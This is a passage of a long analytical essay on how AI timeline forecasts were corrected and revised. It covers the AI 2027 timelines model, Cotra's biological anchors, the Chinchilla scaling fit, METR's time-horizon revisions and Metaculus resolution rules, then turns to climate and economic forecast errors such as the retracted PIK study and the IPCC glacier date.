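Lifland, the supplement's lead author, was slower to add a warning about guesswork. He conceded in the June comment thread that the number of guessed parameters was not prominently stated in the forecast. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because readers outside the online rationalist community, where most of this debate took place, might then dismiss a forecast he considered quite informative, though he said this might be motivated reasoning. The disclaimer went up in December. Until then, readers had to work out the extent of the guesswork from the supplement's tables.

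### FutureSearch keeps its version

FutureSearch, the firm that supplied three forecasters for the timelines supplement, had published its own article on the day AI 2027 came out. In that article, *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) argued that most of the story's developments would happen much later than it described. They expected that real experiments taking weeks or months would slow research, and they doubted that many companies would put most of their resources into AI for internal use when they could earn money from customers. They also thought governments would have more time to intervene.

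On 2 October 2025 FutureSearch added a note that the article "is being preserved as originally published", as a record of what the firm had predicted and where it had disagreed. This is a sensible way to treat an old forecast, because FutureSearch did not have to defend its numbers as current and could not improve them after the fact. But the note doesn't mention the faults that critics had found in the model by then, and the article's header now includes the words "Updated March 30, 2026" with no explanation of what changed. Perhaps only the layout changed, but a reader can't tell whether the article is still as originally published.

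The timelines supplement also ran the benchmarks and gaps simulation with FutureSearch's estimates, which gave a median of 2032. When Lifland revised the model in May, he reran it only with his own parameters, and the supplement's summary table has "N/A" for FutureSearch and Jurkovic in both of the new rows. The earlier model results for FutureSearch and Jurkovic remain uncorrected.

### The December notes

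In late 2025, while preparing a new model, the AI Futures Project answered titotal at length and annotated the old page. Most of the notes added to Lifland and Jurkovic's page that December clarify the wording or admit a fault described in the previous section. The authors generally left the old text in place. For example, the argument about release dates is still in its footnote, now preceded by "We now believe this argument was mistaken". Lifland had agreed in June to remove it. Marking the argument was better than removing it, because readers of titotal's objection can still find the passage he objected to, but the note came about six months after Lifland conceded the point.

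One note describes an error that had not come up in the public argument. To estimate how long AI would take to meet the superhuman coder's cost and speed requirements, Lifland had used speed and cost when he should have used speed and the number of copies. His original calculation gave a range of 0.35 to 1.5 years. The correct calculation would have given 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 years from another, which raises the geometric mean from about 9 months to about 14. The note does not state how this would change the forecast arrival date.

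The note on the speed-up bug gives the bug's effect, but the summary table at the top of the page stops at the May update. The fully corrected result appears only in the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal. With every fix that titotal and Johnson had prompted, plus a few small ones of the team's own, the time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The May update already included 18 of the 27 months, and the remaining nine match the bug's effect. Johnson's suggestions therefore moved the median about twice as far as the bug exposed by titotal's much better-known critique.

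The project considered this sort of revision normal in a young field and denied that it showed the model had been bad. But the corrections roughly doubled the wait for the median date, which was 28 months away in April 2025 and 55 months away in the repaired model. Since 30% is far from negligible, readers could still believe that superhuman coders might arrive by 2027, but they could no longer plan around the original median.

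### A new model and a shift of three to five years

At the end of December the project published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, and added a notice dated 31 December to the top of the old supplement, linking to "a revamped timelines and takeoff model". The new model has no RE-Bench section. Its simulation begins in 2012 so the forecasters can check whether it reproduces the past, which they had not done in April. It also comes with a website where readers can change the parameters and see how the forecast dates change.

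The AI Futures Project's announcement put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the old model had, though an early copy gave the shift as about 3 years. For the superhuman coder, the old model gave medians of 2027 and 2028, and the new model gave 2032. The group attributed the shift primarily to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and said these improvements had changed its views more than the new evidence had.

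The authors candidly attributed most of the change to their better model, though they could easily have blamed progress in 2025, which had been slower than in the story. This implies that most of the change was avoidable, since they could in principle have built the better model in April. But outsiders can't easily check the attribution, because the two models differ in structure and the new one concentrates on a different milestone, the Automated Coder. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of the January clarification, the AI Futures Project explained that this milestone was somewhat weaker and seemed more appropriate. A weaker milestone should arrive earlier, so anyone who compares an old date for the superhuman coder with a new one for the Automated Coder will underestimate how far the forecast moved.

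Lifland's changing estimates give the attribution some support. His median for AGI was 2035 in mid-2024. It dropped to 2032 that December, when early versions of the timelines model gave shorter timelines than he had expected and AI had scored higher on RE-Bench than he would have guessed. It was 2031 when AI 2027 came out, so a flawed model had helped take about four years off his estimate. His median then rose to 2033 after the corrections and returned to 2035 in November 2025, when he saw intermediate results from the new model.

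It is less clear why Kokotajlo's forecast moved. His AGI median went from 2028 in April to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he largely shared. In November he said it was around 2030 and remarked that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, which is a reason based on evidence. He had made most of his move before the new model came out, although he may well have seen early results. In the December announcement he wrote that the model clashed with his intuition that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He mostly went with the model because he suspected his intuition was wrong.

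Neither forecaster adopted the new model's output unchanged. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032. One of his main reasons was that the model might contain unknown mistakes. He was glad he had made the same kind of allowance in April, but he thought the new model needed a smaller one because the team had tested it much more.

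### 2026: clarification, then earlier dates

In January the AI Futures Project responded to newspapers that had confused its modes and medians, and included a history of both forecasters' medians since 2018. It admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Without changing the model itself, it also switched the default forecast on the model's website from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's, which changed the date visitors saw first. It made the switch because the press kept attributing Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo.

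Kokotajlo and Lifland both changed their forecasts far more before anyone found an error in the timelines model than they did afterwards. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2038 at the start of 2024. The later, smaller changes received much more attention because they published them alongside a model and a famous title.

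The dates then moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's first quarterly update, published on 2 April 2026 with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by about as much. Before the update, Lifland had told AXRP that his timelines might get a bit shorter, and had mentioned the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding product. Kokotajlo's forecast had therefore gone against his intuition for only about three months.

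The August update changed the method more than the date. Besides extrapolating the time horizon, Lifland and colleagues now used two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time left is

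$$t = T\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

where $U_0$ is the uplift today, $U_{AC}$ the uplift at the milestone and $T$ the doubling time. Kokotajlo's middle values were 2, 20 and 5 months, which give about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. No one needs to guess what time horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff.

Today's uplift is also uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest value that METR's research allowed, while Anthropic staff had estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an internal survey. With his other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. He was encouraged that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods all gave nearly the same date. The team acknowledged that it might have chosen parameters that confirmed what it already believed. It had tried not to look at results beforehand,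 but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift parameters.

The August update also contains corrections. The forecasters had left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with better algorithms, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. They also found that they had never settled whether their forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical slowdowns. Their supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters had hardly thought about it, and some had assumed the opposite. They said later forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes forecasts from the preceding months harder to compare with the new ones, and with the original forecast, which had explicitly excluded slowdowns.

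In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which they estimated real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later added a note, marked July 2026, raising the figure to about 75%.

The November update went further than any before it, giving better than even odds of an AI researcher in 2027. The project places that milestone after the Automated Coder, so the forecast implies that coding automation will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed slightly and put the chance somewhat under 50%. He also complained that many of the people who shortened their timelines that month should have done so months earlier. If he is right, forecasters can update regularly and still respond late to evidence.

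### The estimates side by side

The table below gives medians from Lifland and Jurkovic and from the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, model announcement, January history and April update. SC stands for superhuman coder and AC for Automated Coder. A dash means that these sources give no number.

| Estimate | When made | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC, model output, time-horizon method | April 2025 | August 2027 | – |
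| | May 2025 | February 2029 | – |
| | December 2025, all fixes | November 2029 | – |
| SC, model output, benchmarks and gaps | April 2025 | December 2028 | – |
| | May 2025 | March 2030 | – |
| SC, model output, AI Futures Model | December 2025 | 2032 | – |
| SC, all things considered | April 2025 | 2030 | – |
| AC, model output, AI Futures Model | December 2025 | late 2030 | – |
| AC, all things considered | around January 2026 | mid 2032 | late 2029 |
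| | April 2026 | earlier by a similar amount | mid 2028 |
| AGI, all things considered | April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 |
| | July and August 2025 | 2033 | end of 2029 |
| | November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 |
| | January 2026 | January 2035 | December 2030 |

The model's forecast for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, a larger shift than the forecasters made in their own AGI medians. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median moved by about three and a half years and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half, if a forecast given only as a year means the middle of that year. Lifland told AXRP that he remembered moving his forecasts back by "one to three years or something like that". That is a little less than the recorded change in his AGI median, and such slips are a good reason to keep a dated list of forecasts.

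### What stayed up

The authors never retracted or withdrew any part of AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's front page for the scenario still has the title, the publication date of 3 April 2025, both endings, and links to the supplements and a PDF. In the introduction, they still call the story their "best guess" about what the next decade might look like. They did correct the publicised graph, which now shows the original curve alongside real runs of the model, and they marked both the graph and the text beside it as edited.

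The main change to the front page is a bracketed paragraph marked "Added Nov 22 2025, to prevent misunderstandings". In it the authors say that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 "was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The page's original first footnote, quoted in a comment under Zvi's analysis, already described the story as something like the authors' mode and their median as somewhat later. The new paragraph moved this point into the introduction seven months after publication. Neither version gives the medians.

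The paragraph has also changed since the date it carries. When the AI Futures Project quoted it in December, it ended with a link to "more detail on our views". It now ends with a link to "our latest forecasts", but that link goes to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's numbers from 26 January 2026, which the April update replaced. The same page advertises *AI 2040*, a scenario the group published later that year, after the April update. These lapses are small, but they affect the only sentence on the front page where readers can find a link to a current forecast.

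The paragraph is about uncertainty and doesn't mention an error. Readers learn that the timelines model had a bug only if they reach the supplement's section on research speed-ups or find the reply to titotal on the project's blog. The authors could defend this omission by saying they had not derived the story from the model. But the front page presents the supplements as the research behind the scenario, and the authors needed only one more sentence there to tell readers that they had since corrected and replaced one of them.

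## How have errors in other AI forecasts been handled?

Before AI 2027, one of the most influential AI forecasts was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of its main inputs turned out to be badly wrong, and Cotra wrote a new forecast. Part of a famous 2022 formula for training language models also turned out to be badly wrong, but the researchers who published it left their paper as it was. In 2026, METR found a mistake in the calculation behind its time horizons and recalculated everything. Prediction websites have standing rules for a related problem, which is when the question itself is faulty.

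### Biological anchors

Cotra's report forecast "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain and biological evolution as rough guides, or "anchors", to how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford it. In simplified form, that happens in the first year $t$ when

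$$S(t)\times P(t)\times G(t)\ \ge\ R$$

where $R$ is the computation needed with 2020 methods, $S$ is what a developer will spend, $P$ is how much computation a dollar buys, and $G$ is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement since 2020. Her median was about 2050.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She gave three main reasons: AI had progressed surprisingly fast, it seemed more plausible that training on short tasks with quick feedback would be enough, and she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative.

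The ten-year shift overstates how much Cotra changed her mind about the original milestone, because switching to an easier milestone brings the date forward by itself. The same is true of the AI Futures Project's later switch to a weaker coding milestone.

Later events made it possible to check each input separately. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra was close on company spending and the price of computation, in effect predicting the data center boom, but that she had algorithms improving by about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. The computation needed for a given result halves every 2.6 years at 30% and in under eight months at 200%. After five years, the cumulative improvement $G$ is 3.7 at the lower rate and 243 at the higher, so the model would overestimate the computation needed for the same AI by a factor of about 65.

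Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing in the report that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. But the warning was in the section on algorithms, and most people knew only the 2050 median.

Cotra's 2022 revision may not have directly fixed the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* counted about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. If the commenter is right, her forecast moved in the right direction while its least accurate input stayed roughly the same. A forecaster who adjusts the final date can easily miss such an error because the new date looks better.

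Cotra superseded the 2020 report rather than retracting it, publishing a separate, dated post that gave new probabilities and her reasons for them. Many forecasters have since moved from biological comparisons to measured trends in what AI can do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), for instance, mentions a METR researcher's own model of when AI research will be almost fully automated, which is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

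Cotra now works at METR and makes forecasts in terms of time horizons. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative". By then METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. She didn't take that estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if horizons that long could still be measured.

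Cotra was responding to new data, and the January forecast contained no bug. She could have waited until December to score it. By publishing in March, with a link to the old forecast and its percentiles, she let readers stop relying on it ten months earlier.

### The faulty fit in the Chinchilla paper

One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* thought Cotra had left out major evidence against the neural-network part of her model. The evidence came from a DeepMind paper published a few months before.

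Language models learn from text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that developers should increase model size and training data at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones. Their "scaling law" is a forecast in a narrow sense, since developers use it to predict how well a model will perform before they pay to train it.

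They estimated the balance in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data, they varied the model size at fixed amounts of computation, and they fitted a formula to all the results:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ is its number of parameters and $D$ is its number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data. The other two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

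In *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. The group didn't have the data, so it recovered them from a chart in the original paper by reading the position and colour of each dot in the image file. It then ran the same fitting procedure on 240 of the recovered points.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
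|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

According to the published formula, a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 4.9 trillion tokens, but the refitted formula gives about 1.4 trillion (last row). Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with their other two methods but not with their published formula.

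Another warning sign was the narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval was about 50 times as wide.

After Epoch AI published, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the original paper, explained on Twitter what had gone wrong. Fitting software adjusts the parameters step by step and stops when the total error barely improves any more. Hoffmann and colleagues had given it the average error per training run instead of the sum. With over 400 runs, every improvement looked over 400 times smaller, so the software stopped too soon. It also stopped too soon when they estimated their uncertainty, so the parameters hardly moved from where they started and the results looked extremely consistent.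 Epoch AI could reproduce the published formula by repeating this mistake.

The paper also had a reporting error. Its main text rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to that power, the rounding makes the data term about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens. This accounted for most of the visible mismatch between the formula and the data. Restoring the missing digits, which were in comments in the paper's source file, still left a formula that recommended too much data, because of a more important bug that Besiroglu and colleagues also found.

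Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged the bug promptly and specifically, but did so on social media. In June 2026 the preprint's public record still listed only the version submitted on 29 March 2022, without a correction. Besiroglu and colleagues, who had criticized the preprint, revised their own paper to include Borgeaud's explanation, so readers have to find that paper to learn what Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged.

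The paper's main advice held up because two other methods supported it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how changes to the original analysis affected the advice and also concluded that it was robust. That robustness doesn't extend to work that relied on the formula's exact numbers, such as theories of why scaling works or estimates of how to divide spending between training a model and running it. The corrected fit is also much less certain at large scales. For models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that it was consistent with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

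Researchers are still finding problems with these methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the method that compares models at fixed amounts of computation, which is probably the most popular of the three. *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026) describes the formula method as widely used. The paper follows common practice by averaging the error and keeping the fitting software's default stopping rule, the same combination that caused the 2022 bug. The fit won't necessarily stop too early on other data, but anyone who copies the procedure should check.

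### METR's revised horizons

METR changed its time horizon estimates twice in early 2026. The first change, on 29 January, came from a new set of tasks and was not purely a correction. The second, on 3 March, only fixed a mistake in how METR converted the results into horizons.

The January version has 228 tasks instead of 170. Besides removing and repairing defective tasks, METR added 73 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. It then recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 AI systems. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed too much adaptation, or had been too far behind the best systems of their time to affect the trend. Its announcement gives the old and new figures together, including these:

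| | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
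| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

The revision lowered the horizons of older systems and raised those of newer ones, so the trend became steeper, even though most of the new horizons fall within the old error bars. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means that horizons grow 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold. The longer trend since 2019 stayed at about seven months per doubling, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest systems.

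METR had also switched to different testing software, which could have caused some of the change. To check, it ran three AI systems on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. The results were very close. For o3, for example, they were 116 and 119 minutes. METR concluded that most of the change came from the tasks and from chance, and that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR is therefore now measuring something slightly different, so the new doubling time is not simply a correction of the old one.

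The March mistake was the penalty that made METR's fitted curves too shallow. As METR explained on 20 March, the program chose the horizon $h$ and steepness $\beta$ that maximised

$$10\times\ell(h,\beta)-\beta^2$$

where $\ell$ measures how well the curve fits the results and $\beta^2$ is the penalty. The best systems succeed at most of METR's tasks, so a curve that falls too gently reaches 50% too far out and makes their horizon too long. For weak systems it tends to make the horizon too short. METR fixed this by replacing the 10 with 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible.

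After the fix, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. The fix lowered recent systems' horizons by at most 20%, so the earlier figure can't have been much above 15 hours. It generally raised 80% horizons, so the 15-minute horizon that AI 2027's timelines model started from was probably slightly too short.

The admitted mistake affects a forecast less than the new tasks do. Over the roughly 16 doublings that Lifland thought remained, changing a constant doubling time from 165 to 131 days makes the forecast date about a year and a half earlier, while cutting the starting horizon by 20% makes it about six weeks later. But the mistake also made growth look somewhat too fast, because it lengthened the horizons of strong systems and shortened those of weak ones. This affects the 131-day figure, which METR calculated in January, when the penalty was still in the program.

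METR keeps a dated list of updates on its main time-horizon page. The entry for 3 March reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", with no figures. METR published the full explanation 17 days later in a separate note, with a chart of every system's horizon before and after the correction. The page has no option to view the new task set's figures from before the correction. Neither the list nor the note names the person who found the mistake.

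Besides the mistake, the March note describes how sensitive the curve was to particular tasks. When METR's analyst gave Opus 4.6 a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and pushing its 50% point further out. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the system on any of them.

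In May 2026 METR added a warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR kept publishing the estimates, so this was neither a correction nor a retraction. Kinniment and colleagues devoted a section of METR's November update to robustness checks and an appendix to diagnostics of the time horizons.

Outsiders can check much of this because METR publishes its analysis code and data. METR had treated each task's human completion time as exact and ignored failed attempts by people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted those failures, which raised AI horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own rough adjustment for errors in task lengths lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. These adjustments address different problems, so they don't simply cancel out, and nobody yet knows the net effect.

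The doubling time was more robust, changing by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon could change by a factor of 2.3, but this is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent rate. The trend itself could be distorted if METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

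### When the question is faulty

METR warns that its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Cotra's January forecast had a median of 24 hours, so it may be impossible to score accurately, even if it was reasonable.

Prediction platforms regularly deal with errors in their questions and answers. On Metaculus, people give probabilities for questions with written rules for deciding the answer, and the site scores them once it has "resolved" the question. According to its FAQ, Metaculus can resolve a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when the question was defective, for instance because it was underspecified or one of its assumptions failed. Nobody gets a score in either case. If Metaculus finds that it resolved a sound question incorrectly, it can re-resolve the question and change the scores accordingly.

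The difference matters a lot to individual forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's baseline score for someone who keeps the same forecast throughout is

$$100\times(1+\log_2 p)$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave to what actually happened. A 50% forecast always scores zero. Here is how two other forecasts of "yes" would do:

| Forecast of "yes" | Resolves yes | Re-resolves to no | Annulled |
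|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +26 | −32 | no score |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | no score |

The confident forecaster loses 317 points if the question is re-resolved, but only the 85 they had gained if it is annulled. Forecasters therefore have a reason to argue that a question was defective when they are about to lose points, and to defend it when they are about to gain them.

Annulment can also make a group of forecasters look better calibrated than they are. Suppose they give a 90% chance to each of ten events and eight happen. If Metaculus annuls one of the two misses, the record becomes eight out of nine, or 89%, which is close to the 90% they forecast. This is only a problem if questions with surprising outcomes are more likely to be annulled than others, but people probably do read the rules more closely when an outcome surprises them.

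After METR's March correction, how a forecasting question should be resolved can depend heavily on its wording. Suppose a question had asked whether METR would report a horizon above some threshold by the end of February, and the original figure was above the threshold but the corrected one was below it. "Yes" would still be the right answer, because METR did report it. If the question had asked whether an AI really had such a horizon, there would be a good case for re-resolving it to "no". If the wording fitted both readings, annulment would be the fairest choice. A question writer can avoid the dispute by specifying in advance which version of the data counts and whether later corrections matter.

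### Common habits and differences

In all these cases the old work stayed readable, as it did with AI 2027, and nobody formally retracted anything. Readers can still see the original claims, but the wrong numbers also remain in circulation, so readers need an easy way to find out about the change.

METR handles corrections best of the three, with a dated entry on the page people use. Cotra states clearly what she now believes, but in separate posts. The Chinchilla team was open about its bug but never added a corrected formula to the paper, so the best available version comes from critics who worked with data they recovered from a figure. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that METR edits its page whenever it tests a new AI system, so adding a correction takes little extra work. Researchers who finished a paper years ago have no such routine, and few people reward them for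 going back to correct it.

METR recalculated its measurements and Cotra changed her forecast, while Metaculus changes only a question's recorded outcome or removes the question from the scores. Metaculus doesn't let forecasters improve an old probability after they learn the answer. Anyone who revises a published model can also guard against hindsight by scoring the original forecast separately from the revised one.

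## What have forecasters outside AI done when part of a model failed?

Nobody has formally retracted any of the AI forecasts described so far. Climate scientists, economists and epidemiologists have dealt with similar failures for longer, sometimes under written rules. In five well-known cases, they retracted a paper, deleted a single claim, ran an adjusted model beside the original, retired a scenario, and defended a program after an outsider reran it.

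### A result that depended on Uzbekistan

The retracted forecast, *The economic commitment of climate change*, appeared in *Nature* on 17 April 2024. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), estimated that climate change would make global income 19% lower around 2050 than it would otherwise be. That loss amounted to $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. For 2100, with high emissions, they estimated a loss of 62%, about three times as much as earlier studies had found. Their model related past economic growth to temperature and rainfall in regions within countries, then applied that relationship to the future climate.

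Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang reran the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, removing Uzbekistan lowered the projected loss from 19% to 6% for 2050 and from 62% to 23% for 2100, while removing any other country made only a slight difference. The data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000, but the World Bank's figures show it growing by roughly 4% that year. The 6% isn't a corrected forecast because, as Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* notes, the critics had not systematically checked the other countries' data.

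A second critique came from Christof Schötz, who worked at the Technical University of Munich and also at PIK. The study had about 20 regions per country and treated them as largely independent evidence. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, found that the model's errors for regions of the same country had an average correlation of 0.65. If $k$ regions all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

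$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent regions. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is 1.5. A regression is more complicated than an average, but it has the same problem. When Schötz allowed for these correlations, the effect of annual temperature was no longer statistically significant. The first year in which the damage from high emissions could be told apart from the damage from low emissions moved from 2049 to after 2100.

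The authors posted a revised analysis on 6 August 2025, the day *Nature* published the first critique. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) reports that the estimated loss fell from 19% to 17%, or from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, and that the estimated damage fell from six times the cost of limiting warming to five. *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (St. John, 2025) reports that the chance that damage by mid-century would cost more than acting against it fell from 99% to 91%. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction and retracted the paper on 3 December with the authors' agreement. PIK's repository still has the paper, marked "[retracted]".

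In a statement to the website Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) listed the conclusions the authors think still hold: climate change does substantial economic harm, the harm outweighs the cost of ambitious action, and the countries that contributed least to the problem suffer most. They also pointed out that other research supports these conclusions. That is a good reason to believe them, but it doesn't depend on this paper.

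The estimate fell from 19% to 17% after the authors both repaired the Uzbek data and added controls for underlying economic trends. Hsiang objected to "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want". The authors replied that the new controls made their estimates more robust. Both could be right. PIK's announcements give only the combined effect of the two changes, so the small difference doesn't show that the data error was minor. To judge that, readers would need to know what the original method gives with the repaired data.

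The authors also disagreed with Schötz about the correlations between regions. They had found that these fade with distance, so their main analysis ignores them beyond 500 km, although they also show results with other cut-offs and with regions grouped by country. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this still missed many strong correlations, because regions in the same economic zone move together however far apart they are. His figures support this, with an average correlation within a country of 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 for regions further apart. The direction of the published conclusion therefore stayed the same, but its size is in dispute and the study's evidence is much weaker than it first appeared.

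### The glacier date

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a 938-page volume with errors in one paragraph. One sentence gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The next put their area at 500,000 square kilometres, shrinking to 100,000 by the same year. Their actual area was about 33,000 square kilometres, a third of what was supposed to remain in 2035.

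*Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) traced most of the IPCC's paragraph on Himalayan glaciers to a 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. The shrinkage figures came from a Russian glaciologist, V. M. Kotlyakov, who had written about all the glaciers outside the polar regions and given the year as 2350, which the magazine printed as 2035. The magazine attributed the prediction that the glaciers would disappear to another report, which makes no such prediction. The IPCC's table of glaciers has the same arithmetic error as the magazine's, with one glacier's retreat of 2,840 metres divided by 21 years instead of 121.

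The IPCC had several chances to catch this error, but the claim stayed in print for nearly three years. One reviewer pointed out that the two sentences contradicted each other, and Japan's government questioned how likely the melting was. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and an author of another volume of the same report, says he warned the IPCC in 2006, before publication.

On 20 January 2010, the leaders of the IPCC (2010) expressed regret that the panel's standards of evidence had not been properly applied. They defended a separate summary report's broader conclusion that glacier loss would speed up during the century and reduce water supplies. The IPCC's *Errata* (2013) replace the passage with "Many Himalayan glaciers are retreating" and correct one glacier's rate of retreat from 135.2 metres a year to 23.5. The IPCC still said that glaciers were retreating, but it withdrew the date without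 offering another. This is reasonable when the original number had no basis, because there is no calculation to correct.

The IPCC then wrote a protocol for handling future errors (IPCC, 2011). It covers errors that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, but not new knowledge, differences of opinion or new interpretations. Anyone can report an error to the IPCC's secretariat, and the current heads of the relevant working group then decide, with its bureau, whether to act. They consult the chapter's authors, who can't close the case by denying the error. If the authors deny it, a small review group examines the text. If that doesn't settle the matter, a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter takes over. Each group generally has two months. If they still can't agree, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which reports the alleged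 error and says it is unresolved. For every erratum, the working group's heads must also check whether the error affects the summary for policymakers.

### GDPNow and the gold bars

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta had to act much faster in early 2025. Its GDPNow model estimates US economic growth for the current quarter before official figures are available, by adding up the parts of GDP:

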